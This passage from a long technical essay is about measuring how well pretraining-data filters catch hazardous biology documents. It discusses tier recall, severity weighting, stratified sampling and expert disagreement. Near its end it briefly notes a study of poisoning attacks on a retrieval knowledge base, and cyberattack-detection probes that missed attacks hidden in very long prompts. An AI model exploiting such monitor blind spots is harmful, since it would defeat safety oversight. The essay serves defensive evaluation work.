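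Small groups are also hard to detect. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard algorithms for sorting data into groups often missed small ones, even when these were clearly separate from the rest, and that the small groups frequently had poor results. To find them, they had to divide the data more finely and then discard the spurious groups. On four image classification tasks, performance on the worst group their method found was a much better estimate of the true worst-group performance than overall performance was, closing more than half of the gap on average.

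They also give a theoretical reason for optimism. If two groups look identical to a classifier, it must perform equally well on both. So if it performs much worse on one, the groups must differ in features that an algorithm could detect. This reasoning applies to text as well as images, although both teams tested their methods only on images.

A developer who finds a group of documents that the filter often misses may still not know why it misses them. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines classifiers for mammograms, where a patient's age, race and breast density are related to one another and to what the image shows. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, was associated with a higher risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers adjusted for age, race and breast density. A similar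 analysis of a hazard filter would need to separate the effect of a document being a protocol from the effects of its length and source. If the filter missed protocols only because they were short, for example, training it on more long protocols would not help.

All these methods require a test set that contains some of the documents in question, because no algorithm can detect a weakness on protocols if the test set contains no protocols.

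### The test set behind the 98 per cent

O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist terms and most of their test positives from the same collection, the proxy papers released with WMDP-Bio. The terms came from 15,231 papers in the training portion, the test used 2,444 others, and all rewrites of a paper stayed in the same portion as the original. The blocklist's 98 per cent recall is therefore a fair estimate of how well it would do on new papers from that collection, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do on hazardous documents that other people wrote for other purposes.

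The choice of papers also probably limits how severe the test documents are. Li and colleagues wrote questions about the practical stage of biological work, which they describe as protocols, reagents and equipment, but they used mainly knowledge that provides little uplift and that a person with little skill could easily find online. The papers are real research, and many presumably have detailed methods sections, but the researchers did not choose them to represent the most useful instructions.

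The machine rewrites add variety in format but not much in vocabulary. For the lectures and articles, O'Brien and colleagues told the model to keep all the technical terminology and numerical data. For the exams, they asked for questions on technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. A rewritten review of yeast strains would still name many of the same strains. A blocklist matches terms, so a rewrite that preserves them is an easy test for it.

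None of the three formats is a protocol, because asking a model to turn a paper on a dangerous subject into working instructions would defeat the purpose of using safe proxies. But this means the test never gives the filter a document made up mainly of steps and quantities, without the introduction and discussion that surround them in a paper.

The web pages might have filled this gap, but the blocklist had already flagged them all, as the published scores confirm. The following figures are a calculation from the scores and document counts, not numbers that O'Brien and colleagues report:

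| | Papers and rewrites | With web pages added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 9,782 | 10,809 | 1,027 |
| Misses | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Harmless documents | 12,884 | 19,521 | 6,637 |
| False positives | about 6,864 | about 13,499 | about 6,635 |

The two increases in the bottom rows differ only because of rounding. Adding a million more pages chosen this way would push recall towards 100 per cent without testing the blocklist.

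A test set estimates overall recall on a mix of documents that differs from the web's. If none of the positives in the test set are protocols, the recall for protocols has a weight of zero in the tier identity, and the overall figure would be 98 per cent whether the filter caught all the protocols on the web or none. A high overall figure guarantees a minimum recall only for large groups that the test set contains.

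Even within the test set, the single recall figure doesn't show how many of the original papers were missed. Recall on the papers could be anywhere from 92.1 per cent, if all 194 misses were papers, to 100 per cent, if all were rewrites. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers of medical software to mark out the relevant subsets of a test set and evaluate each one separately, which it calls an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. O'Brien and colleagues already know which of their documents are papers, rewrites and web pages, so they could report recall for each without any new labelling.

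Recall for a small subset also needs a margin of error. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends giving confidence intervals for the sensitivity of each subgroup. If a test set contains only five protocols, a filter that catches just 55 per cent of protocols would still catch all five about one time in 20, so a perfect score is weak evidence.

An easy first step would be to read the 194 misses, which would probably take one biologist a week or two. This would show whether they were mostly short exams, papers on marginal subjects or texts with a lot of practical detail. If practical texts were much more common among the misses than among the documents the blocklist caught, that would be direct evidence of the problem. Otherwise, the concern would apply only to kinds of document that the test set lacks.

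### The 40 per cent rule

A blocklist could still catch protocols that its developers never tested if it contained the words that protocols use. Whether it contains them depends partly on how the developers chose the terms. They included a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in proxy papers rather than general biology papers, which prevents the filter from flagging every page about biology.

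There were far more general papers than proxy papers, so the rule is stricter than it sounds. Proxy papers made up only 21 per cent of the expert-labelled training documents. A term that was equally common in proxy papers and the other documents would therefore have only 21 per cent of its occurrences in the proxy papers, and the rule would drop it. To reach 40 per cent, a term must be about 2.6 times as common in proxy papers as in the others. (O'Brien and colleagues also describe the rule as a ratio between the two kinds of paper. On that reading a term would need to be only about one and a half times as common, but the rule would still drop terms that were equally common in both.)

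In the yeast example, suppose that half of the yeast papers and half of the other biology papers mention an incubator. "Incubator" would appear in about 7,600 yeast papers and 29,500 others. Yeast papers would make up only 21 per cent of the papers containing the word, so it would be left off the list. If a strain name appeared in 2 per cent of yeast papers and 0.1 per cent of the others, yeast papers would make up 84 per cent of the papers containing it, and it would stay on the list. The rule keeps terms that identify a document's subject and tends to discard those that describe ordinary laboratory work.

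This makes little difference for a review, which is full of strain names, but a protocol could lose most of its matches. Suppose that protocols contained ten candidate terms on average, seven of them for ordinary supplies and techniques, and that the rule dropped those seven. If terms occur independently, the filter would miss about 1 protocol in 5, up from 1 in 2,000 without the rule. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly technical documents could lose their advantage if the rule dropped most of their technical terms.

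The researchers chose the 40 per cent figure by trying several values on a validation set with the same composition as the test set. The validation positives were papers and rewrites full of subject terms, plus web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Dropping laboratory vocabulary would barely reduce recall on documents like these and would improve precision. The researchers might have chosen a lower figure if the validation set had included protocols.

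However, the rule does not seem to have removed all the laboratory vocabulary from the finished list. In the published random sample of 100 terms, which includes "bioinformatics", at least a dozen are general methods, reagents or kits that laboratories use for all sorts of harmless work. If the sample is representative, the full list contains several hundred such terms. This is partly because the instructions for extracting keywords covered scientific processes and methods as well as the names of organisms. The proxy papers also concentrate on viruses, which researchers grow in cultured cells, so cell-culture supplies are probably more common in them than in biology as a whole, and a reagent can pass the rule for that reason even if it has nothing to do with weapons.

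This is evidence against the worry, because a protocol needs only two matches and may well mention two common reagents. But the sample is not conclusive, because it shows which terms the rule kept and not which ones it removed. A developer could check by counting how many listed terms appear in each of a set of harmless laboratory protocols, before and after applying the rule to the list.

The filter removes a document if even one chunk scores above the threshold, so a single page of instructions can be enough to remove an entire manual, even if the rest is harmless. Documents with several relevant chunks are also more likely to be removed. If each chunk had a 60 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a document with four of them would have a 97 per cent chance of removal.

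Short documents benefit much less. The classifier can process 8,192 tokens at once, or roughly 6,000 words, so many protocols would probably fit in one chunk and have only one chance to be flagged. If a protocol has fewer than two blocklist matches, it never reaches the classifier.

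## Weighting recall by severity

Protocols are so rare that ordinary recall barely changes when a filter misses them. A developer who has sorted the hazardous test documents into severity tiers can use three better measures. Tier recall is recall computed separately for each tier, and worst-tier recall is the lowest of those figures. Severity-weighted recall is a single figure in which each document counts in proportion to its severity.

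To calculate severity-weighted recall, the developer gives every hazardous document a weight, adds up the weights of the documents the filter catches, and divides by the total weight of all the hazardous documents. If tier *k* contains *N*ₖ documents with a weight of *w*ₖ each, and the filter's recall within that tier is *r*ₖ, then for three tiers

severity-weighted recall = (*w*₁*N*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*N*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*N*₃*r*₃) / (*w*₁*N*₁ + *w*₂*N*₂ + *w*₃*N*₃)

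Only the ratios between the weights matter, so weights of 5, 50 and 500 give the same result as 1, 10 and 100. If all the weights are equal, they cancel out and the formula gives ordinary recall.

### Two filters

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 hazardous documents: 9,000 general ones, such as news stories, 900 technical ones, such as review articles, and 100 protocols. A developer gives each general document a weight of 1, each technical one 10 and each protocol 100, then compares two filters that remove the same amount of harmless text.

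| | Documents | Weight of each | Total weight | Filter A catches | Filter B catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 8,910 (99%) | 8,550 (95%) |
| Technical | 900 | 10 | 9,000 | 855 (95%) | 855 (95%) |
| Protocol | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 60 (60%) | 90 (90%) |
| **Ordinary recall** | | | | 98.25% | 94.95% |
| **Severity-weighted recall** | | | | 83.8% | 93.2% |
| **Worst-tier recall** | | | | 60% | 90% |

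Filter A catches documents with a total weight of 8,910 + 8,550 + 6,000 = 23,460, out of 28,000. Filter B's total is 26,100. Protocols are only 1 per cent of the documents but carry 36 per cent of the weight, so B's advantage on protocols outweighs A's advantage on general documents.

This result depends on the weights. Filter A catches 360 more general documents than B, B catches 30 more protocols than A, and both catch the same number of technical documents. If a general document has a weight of 1 and a protocol has a weight of *w*, A is ahead when 360 > 30*w*, or *w* < 12. B is better only if missing one protocol is worse than missing 12 general documents. The weight of a technical document affects both scores but can't change which filter is ahead.

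A developer could weight documents by severity and still choose A. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 for increasingly severe tiers, a plausible choice, A scores 97.0 per cent and B scores 94.8 per cent. There are so many more general documents than protocols that weights this similar leave the result close to ordinary recall.

In general, the break-even weight is the number of extra general documents that one filter catches divided by the number of extra protocols that the other catches. If the tier recalls stay the same, it rises as protocols become rarer. With only 10 protocols in the corpus, B would catch three more than A, and the break-even weight would be 120. A developer who wants weighted recall to reflect a filter's performance on a very rare tier needs to give that tier a very large weight.

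### What the figures leave out

Like any average, severity-weighted recall can hide bad results in one tier behind good results in another. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, a third filter that caught every general and technical document but only 81 of the 100 protocols would score 93.2 per cent. B has the same score, but it misses only 10 protocols, while the third filter would miss 19.

The formula also assumes that the harm from misses adds up. Filter A misses 40 protocols and B misses 10, so A's misses in that tier count four times as much. This is reasonable if each protocol contains different information. If most repeat the same instructions, a model might learn about as much from 10 as from 40, and neither filter would have reduced the harm much.

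Reporting recall separately for each tier avoids the averaging, but it doesn't always show which filter is better. Here A is better on general documents and B is better on protocols, so the developer still has to decide which matters more. Recall for a tier can also hide differences between the documents in it. If a filter catches 90 per cent of protocols, the 10 per cent it misses could be the most useful ones, just as the 2 per cent of all documents that a filter misses could be the protocols.

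Worst-tier recall gives a clear ranking without weights, but it ignores which tier has the lowest recall. A filter that catches every technical document, every protocol and half of the news stories has a worst-tier recall of 50 per cent. Filter A scores higher, at 60 per cent, even though it lets through 40 protocols and the other filter lets through none. A developer who cares mainly about protocols should look at recall for that tier, whether or not it is the lowest.

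None of these measures counts the harmless documents that a filter removes, so a filter that deletes the whole corpus scores 100 per cent on all of them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated checks on computer code, notes that an auditor can reach any recall by blocking more. It reports its own auditor's recall of 30.0 per cent only alongside the false-positive rate of 16.0 per cent. The comparison between A and B is fair only because they remove equal amounts of harmless text. If A removed much less of it, the developer could lower A's threshold and might catch many of the missing protocols.

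### Three protocols out of five

In the example so far, the developer knows the true recall for each tier. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from a labelled test set, which is hard for rare tiers.

If the developer draws 500 of the 10,000 hazardous documents at random, the test set will contain on average 450 general documents, 45 technical ones and five protocols. If the filter catches three of five protocols, its estimated recall for protocols is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 to 95 per cent. A filter with 15 per cent recall would catch three or more of the five only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and one with 95 per cent recall would catch three or fewer about as rarely. The filter could therefore miss most protocols or catch nearly all of them.

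Five protocols are also too few to compare two filters reliably. If A's true recall is 60 per cent, B's is 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, A will still catch at least as many of the five as B about one time in five.

Published results for small groups are equally uncertain. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, used a language model to mark answers to questions about medical images and checked its marking against a person's. In one group of nine answers, the model and the person agreed on eight, or 89 per cent, with a confidence interval from 52 to almost 100 per cent.

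Severity weights make the problem worse, because they give the most influence to the tier with the fewest test documents. In the set of 500, each protocol carries 100 of the total weight of 1,400, so catching or missing a single one moves the weighted recall by seven points. The standard error of a weighted recall is the square root of

*W*₁²*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂ + *W*₃²*r*₃(1 − *r*₃)/*n*₃

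where *W*ₖ is the tier's share of the total weight and *n*ₖ is the number of test documents from that tier. For filter A this is 7.9 points, almost as large as the 9.4-point gap between the filters, and protocols account for 98 per cent of the variance. The standard error of A's ordinary recall on the same test set is only 0.6 of a point. A test set can therefore be large enough to measure ordinary recall well and still be nearly useless for measuring severity-weighted recall.

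Measured worst-tier recall also tends to be too low when samples are small, because taking the minimum across tiers often selects a result that is low by chance. If a filter's true recall were 90 per cent in every tier, its measured worst-tier recall would usually be below 90 per cent.

### Testing more of the rare documents

The remedy is to include more protocols than a random draw would provide, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose the developer tests 300 general documents, 100 technical ones and 50 protocols. (Finding 50 protocols, or safe substitutes, is itself a problem.) If A catches 30 of the 50 protocols, the confidence interval for its recall in that tier narrows to 45–74 per cent. If B catches 45, its interval is 78–97 per cent, so the two no longer overlap.

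The correction is to count each test document as many times as needed to represent its tier. There are 9,000 general documents and the test includes 300, so each stands for 30. Each technical document stands for nine, and each protocol stands for two. If A catches 297, 95 and 30 documents, its ordinary recall is

(297 × 30 + 95 × 9 + 30 × 2) / 10,000 = 98.25 per cent

For severity-weighted recall, the developer multiplies these numbers by the severity weights, so a general document counts 30 times, a technical document 90 times and a protocol 200 times. A's score is again 83.8 per cent. Its standard error is now about 2.6 points instead of 7.9, even though the test set has 50 fewer documents. The extra protocols barely change the standard error of ordinary recall, which remains about 0.6 points.

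A developer who skips the correction applies severity weights by accident. In the uncorrected test set, A catches 422 of 450 documents (93.8 per cent) and B catches 425 (94.4 per cent). B is now ahead on what looks like ordinary recall because the test set includes one in every two protocols but only one in every 30 general documents. This gives a protocol 15 times the weight of a general document, which is above the break-even weight of 12. The same thing can happen in any test set whose mix differs from the corpus, including the one O'Brien and colleagues built, in which machine rewrites make up about two thirds of the positives. The recall figure for that set is already weighted, although nobody chose the weights to reflect severity.

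This is a form of the stratified sampling that Wei and colleagues propose. They point out that sorting the documents into groups with an inaccurate classifier makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because a person makes the final decision about each sampled document.

Each tier needs enough documents to measure recall. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026), which tests language models on patent applications, selected 100 cases from a pool of 4,270 and required at least five in every category, because a random draw could have left the rarer ones with fewer. A minimum of five ensures that every category is represented, but as the three protocols out of five show, it is far too low for measuring recall.

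A better method, called Neyman allocation, makes the number sampled from each group proportional to the group's importance multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within it. *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* used a version of this to estimate how many documents in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, were useful for a particular purpose. With 200 documents, it produced a much tighter estimate than an ordinary random sample would have. For filter A and weights of 1, 10 and 100, Neyman allocation would devote 63 per cent of the test set to protocols. In a test set of 450, that is 284 protocols, nearly three times as many as the corpus contains, so the developer should test every protocol available.

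The correction requires an estimate of the number of documents in each tier of the corpus. Severity-weighted recall depends on this number, but tier recall does not. If the corpus contained 200 protocols, the break-even weight would be 6 instead of 12.

The developer can estimate the number by labelling a random sample from each part of the corpus and scaling up, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes. If a part contains *N* documents and *r* out of a sample of *n* are relevant, the estimated total is *Nr*/*n*. But the protocols among the documents the filter kept matter most here, and they are so scarce that a sample will often contain none. The estimate of missed protocols is then zero and the estimated recall is exactly 100 per cent. This can happen because the filter missed no protocols or because the sample was too small to include any. In one of the paper's examples,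 this kind of estimate is strongly biased upward.

### Weights in other fields

Other fields have faced the same problem, and their experience shows when weights change a result.

Search engine researchers often grade how relevant a document is instead of marking it relevant or not. A standard measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives a result more credit for a higher grade and for being nearer the top of the list. A common version gives grades 1, 2 and 3 credits of 1, 3 and 7, respectively. Those weights are steeper than 1, 2 and 4, but they would still rank filter A above filter B.

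*Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) describes another family of search measures, based on how far a user must read to find every relevant item. A filter's scores also rank documents, so a developer could report how much of the corpus the filter would have to remove to catch every known protocol. This figure needs no weights and accounts for the harmless text removed. But one mislabelled or very unusual protocol could determine the result.

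In medicine, researchers can sometimes measure a document's importance instead of judging it. A systematic review combines all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and reviewers increasingly use software to help find them. Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, propose judging such software by how much the studies it misses would change the review's conclusion. They give a hypothetical review of five studies with a combined risk ratio of 2.65. The largest study alone gives 2.63, while another alone gives 0.52, an effect in the opposite direction. Software that found only one of these two studies would have a recall of 20 per cent, whichever one it found.

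They then removed publications at random from real reviews. Removing one from each review reduced average recall to 92 per cent and left 95 per cent of the outcomes unchanged. Removing five reduced recall to 63 per cent and left 76 per cent unchanged. These results give some support to ordinary recall, since losing a few publications did not change most outcomes. But random removal seldom removes the one study that matters, and hazard filters may not miss documents at random. Kusa and colleagues also scored 74 sets of results from real search systems by their effect on the reviews, and this gave a different assessment of the systems from standard measures.

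In other fields, experts set the weights in advance. Haurum and Moeslund (2021), in *Sewer-ML*, assembled 1.3 million images from inspections of Danish sewers and used the industry's own scores for the economic consequences of each defect. Cracks, breaks and collapses have a weight of 1.00, displaced joints 0.64 and settled deposits 0.08. For each kind of defect they calculated an F2 score, a combination of precision and recall that favours recall, and then took the weighted average:

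weighted F2 = (*w*₁F2₁ + *w*₂F2₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Haurum and Moeslund's best system achieved a weighted average of 55.1 per cent. Most of the defects it detected poorly were cheap, but the two most expensive kinds were also among those it detected worst. They concluded that improving detection of those two should be the main priority, which they could not have learned from the average alone.

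This formula weights each kind of defect, regardless of how many images there are of it. A developer could weight severity tiers in the same way. With weights of 1, 10 and 100 for whole tiers, filter A scores 63.5 per cent and filter B scores 90.5. Even with equal weights, B leads by 93.3 per cent to 84.7, because each tier counts for a third of the score however few documents it contains. Weighting whole tiers solves the problem of rarity, but the score can no longer be read simply as the share of total severity that the filter catches.

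Weights for medical errors can be steeper. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists, and calculated severity-weighted precision, recall and F1. They gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Nearly every system had lower recall than precision, and most severe errors were failures to recommend something important.

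Steeper weights can lower a score or raise it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated the largest share of a model's answers about medical images that a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate at or below 20 per cent. They first weighted low-, moderate- and high-harm questions equally, then used weights of 1, 2 and 4, then 1, 3 and 9. On one collection of questions, the steepest weights cut the share from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent for the best method of judging the model's confidence. On another collection, the share rose slightly.

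The difference came from how the models' accuracy varied with harm. On the first collection it fell from 79 per cent on low-harm questions to 43 per cent on high-harm ones, while on the second it rose from 38 to 50 per cent. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) found that AI-written reviews of research papers were also better at raising the decisive concerns than at raising concerns in general.

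The same principle holds exactly for severity-weighted recall. It equals ordinary recall plus a correction:

severity-weighted recall = ordinary recall + cov(*w*, *c*) / *w̄*

Here *c* is 1 for a document the filter catches and 0 for one it misses, *w̄* is the average weight, and the covariance is positive if the filter tends to catch documents with higher weights. For filter A the correction is −14.5 points. Severity-weighted recall does not assume that filters miss protocols. If technical documents are the easiest to catch, as defenders of ordinary recall argue, the correction will be positive and weighted recall will be higher than ordinary recall.

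Weights can also differ too little to have a measurable effect. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. Questions affecting life safety had a weight of 3, those on compliance or property risk 2, and general ones 1. Weighting raised the error rate by only 0.005 on average, which was within the margin of uncertainty.

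Severity weighting could hardly have had a larger effect in the building study, because a weighted error rate can be at most the ordinary rate multiplied by the ratio of the largest weight to the average weight. Of the 150 questions, 93 were in the life-safety category, so this ratio was 3 × 150/386, or 1.17. In the two-filter example it is 100/2.8, or about 36. The small effect in the building study is therefore weak evidence about whether severity matters in a corpus where the worst documents are rare.

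The closest precedent in AI safety weights errors by dataset rather than by severity. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They measured error rates on several datasets and combined them into a weighted average, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. Within a dataset, a missed request for a minor attack counts as much as a missed request for a devastating one.

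Even so, the ranking of the classifiers in the study depended heavily on the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but this led to extremely high miss rates, so they raised it to 5. With a weight of 5, the best classifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier. With a weight of 1, it came eighth, and a probe that had been seventh came first. Part of the change is due to the probes' thresholds, which the researchers chose to suit the weights. The probe that came third with a weight of 1 missed 92 per cent of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, but its average was good because it rarely raised false alarms.

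A developer can also use severity weights to train a system. *Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) trained two versions of a medical dialogue model that decides which questions to ask a patient. One treated all diagnostic errors equally, and the other counted severe errors more heavily. The severity-weighted version had a lower score for high-severity errors (0.0435 versus 0.0690) and higher accuracy (93.1 versus 91.3 per cent). The comparison used a single random seed, so luck may explain some of the difference. But it suggests that a developer whose filter does poorly on protocols could try giving them more weight when training the filter's classifier.

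### Who chooses the weights?

The main objection to severity-weighted recall is that the weights are arbitrary. The two-filter example gives no reason to count a protocol 100 times as much as a news story rather than 10 or 1,000 times, and a developer who preferred filter A could have chosen weights of 1, 2 and 4. Published weights often rest on judgement. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, bases 30 per cent of its safety score on avoiding approval of unsupported therapies and 5 per cent on catching unsafe overconfidence. That order is sensible, but weights of 40 and 3 per cent would fit it equally well.

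This objection also applies to ordinary recall, which gives a protocol and a news story the same weight. Equal weighting is itself a judgement about severity, and few people would defend it if asked directly. Ordinary recall is defensible only if the choice of weights makes little difference in practice.

A developer can test that claim by publishing the recall for each tier, along with the number of documents behind it. If one filter has higher recall in every tier, it scores higher with any weights, so nobody needs to choose them. If each filter is better in some tiers, as with A and B, the developer can report the break-even weight. People who disagree about exactly how much worse a protocol is than a news story might still agree that it is more than 12 times worse. *RealVuln* (2026), which compares tools that look for security flaws in software, takes a similar approach to weighting precision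 against recall. It recommends one weighting but publishes its data so that readers can rank the tools using another.

The developer can also calculate the score for a range of weights. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of syphilis testing, where missing an infection is 10 to 100 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If the developer were equally unsure about the weight for protocols, filter B would be better for any weight between 12 and 100, and A only between 10 and 12. With a range of 2 to 50, the choice would be less clear, and the developer would have to narrow the range or find a better filter.

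Sometimes the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), systems that answer medical questions ranked in the same order under every set of weights tested. In the study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the ranking of methods also barely changed, although the scores changed a great deal. The Gemini probes show that rankings are not always this stable.

Stable rankings are also weak evidence that the weights are right. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 by searching for weights that kept the rankings of hazard filters stable. But rankings become stable whenever one tier has nearly all the weight, because the score is then close to recall for that tier alone. Weights of 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 would produce very stable rankings whether or not they reflected uplift.

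Another option is to set a minimum recall for the top tier and use ordinary recall to choose among the filters that meet it. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that conduct medical consultations, combines a weighted score with a separate safety gate for critical errors, such as recommending a drug the patient must never take. A gate prevents good results on minor matters from compensating for a dangerous failure. Kramár and colleagues tried hard cutoffs for false alarms but found the sudden jumps in the score confusing. A gate also needs enough test documents. To be 95 per cent confident that a filter catches more than 90 per cent of protocols, a developer would have to test it on at least 29 protocols and see it catch every one.

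Ideally the weights would come from data. *MedConsultBench* proposes adjusting its weights based on how often errors at each stage of treatment lead to real harm, and Kusa and colleagues can recalculate a review without any given study. Hazard filters have no comparable record of harm. A developer could in principle train models with and without a set of protocols and compare what they learned, but doing this for every kind of document would be extremely expensive.

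Recall for each tier is therefore the most useful figure to publish first. A developer can report that a filter caught 45 of 50 protocols, 95 of 100 technical documents and 285 of 300 general ones without choosing any weights. Anyone who prefers a single score can calculate it from those numbers and an estimate of how common each tier is. The developer still has to decide which documents belong in the top tier, and no choice of weights can correct for a protocol mislabelled as a news story.

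## Whether severity can be rated and how concentrated it is

Weighting recall by severity is useful only if raters can tell which documents are more dangerous and a small share of the documents provides much of the uplift. The weights only add noise to the score if raters can't rank the documents by danger, and ordinary recall needs no correction if every hazardous document provides about the same uplift.

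### Levels for biological data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). They want governments to restrict access to the higher levels before AI developers can train on the data. A dataset's level depends on what a model could be expected to learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
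|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything the other levels do not cover, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) |
| BDL-2 | Properties such as host range and crossover between species, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
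| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural ones, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

This criterion is close to what a filter's developer means by severity, because it depends on what training on the data would add. It combines how dangerous the viruses are with how directly the data describe the properties that make them dangerous. A plain list of viral protein sequences is BDL-1 even if the virus infects people, but adding laboratory measurements of immune evasion could raise it to BDL-3 or BDL-4.

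The levels sort sequences, structures and measurements, not prose. Taken literally, they would put almost any written protocol in BDL-0, which includes every type of data the scheme does not name. To adapt the scheme to text, a developer would have to replace data type as the criterion with something a rater can judge by reading, such as whether a document gives a procedure and how complete that procedure is. The developer would also have to decide whether to rate whole documents or passages, since one page of a long manual may contain all of its hazardous information.

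A harder problem is that a document's severity depends on the rest of the corpus. Bloomfield and colleagues focus on newly created data, which nobody can get elsewhere if its owner restricts access. But a web page often repeats information found on many others. A rater who saw one of 100 copies of a protocol would put it in the top tier, even though removing that copy alone would achieve almost nothing.

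Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses. They assume that a model gains abilities closely related to the information in its training data, and they ask for experiments that test this by including or excluding particular datasets.

### Labels for prompts and papers

BioTIER is closer to text. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote 542 prompts to test whether language models refuse dangerous biological questions and answer harmless ones. They divided the prompts into three sets:

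- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers the narrow range of topics with the highest risk.
- **Biomedical DURC** (149 prompts) covers "dual-use research of concern", which has notable potential for misuse but which legitimate scientists need.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including general questions about risky topics.

Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the content of the first set from pretraining data and giving verified scientists access to the second. A developer could therefore use the sets as severity tiers for a filter, but would have to adapt the labels from questions to documents. Each document could get the tier of the most dangerous question it answers. But a news story might answer a question vaguely while a protocol answers it well enough to act on, and both would get the same tier. BioTIER does not yet grade the quality of answers,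 though Marshall and colleagues note that a slightly wrong answer differs from accurate, actionable guidance.

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. This shows that experts can agree on a set of examples after discussion, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree on random web documents. Test writers can rewrite or drop a prompt that reviewers disagree about, whereas a developer has to rate whatever the corpus contains. Marshall and colleagues also acknowledge that setting a risk threshold involves subjective judgement.

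Language models could rate far more documents than experts can, but BioTIER gives a reason to check their ratings. Of the 52 models tested, most answered every prompt on one theme in the highest-risk set. The four models with the highest refusal rates still answered up to 83 per cent of the prompts on that theme. Models that answered these prompts might still rate their severity correctly, since a model may answer because its developer never trained it to refuse. But if a model failed to recognise a dangerous theme, it would put a whole group of documents in the wrong tier, and checking its labels with a second model might not catch the error.

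Other tiers do not measure severity. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tried three keyword lists on CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus research papers. A compact list designed for high precision removed 0.46 per cent of the records, a hand-picked list of biosafety terms removed 20.87 per cent, and a comprehensive list combining the terms from both removed 70.40 per cent.

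These tiers describe how broad each list is. Nobody graded the papers, so there is no way to tell whether the 0.46 per cent were more dangerous than the rest. Meng and Zhang also used the same lists to screen 60 prompts, using approximate word matching. The broadest list caught 22 of the 30 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 13 of the 30 harmless ones, while the compact list caught 13 and wrongly flagged one.

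The CORD-19 figures show how much a tier's boundaries can matter. On the same papers, the largest removal was about 150 times the smallest. If two developers differed this much on what counts as "protocol-level", their top-tier recall figures would describe different sets of documents.

### How far experts agree

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report some of the most relevant figures on expert disagreement in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked people without expert knowledge to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the help of a language model. Two technical experts and two operational experts, who specialised in how attackers work, then rated each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. Both pairs of experts estimated the chance that the whole plan would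 succeed.

For the biological plans written with a model's help, the technical experts put the average chance of delivering a weapon at 7 per cent, and the operational experts put it at 25 per cent. For mass casualties, the averages were 2.6 and 19.6 per cent. The threshold for concern, based on past plots, was 4 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two averages, so the plans fell below the threshold. The plans would have exceeded it if they had used only the operational experts' ratings.

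Weighted recall depends only on the ratios between weights, so it would not matter if operational experts simply rated everything three and a half times as high as technical experts did. But the difference was not constant. For radiological plans, the two averages for weapon delivery were close, at 23 and 25 per cent. The technical experts therefore rated radiological plans about three times as likely to succeed as biological ones, while the operational experts rated them equally. (The technical experts on these two subjects were largely different people, so some of this may reflect individual habits.)

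Individual ratings varied too. An extra expert joined when two scores differed by at least 30 percentage points on the probability scales, or by three points on the 11-point scales for accuracy and completeness. Ratings of 5 and 34 per cent would not have brought in an extra expert, although the second is almost seven times the first. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often they needed one.

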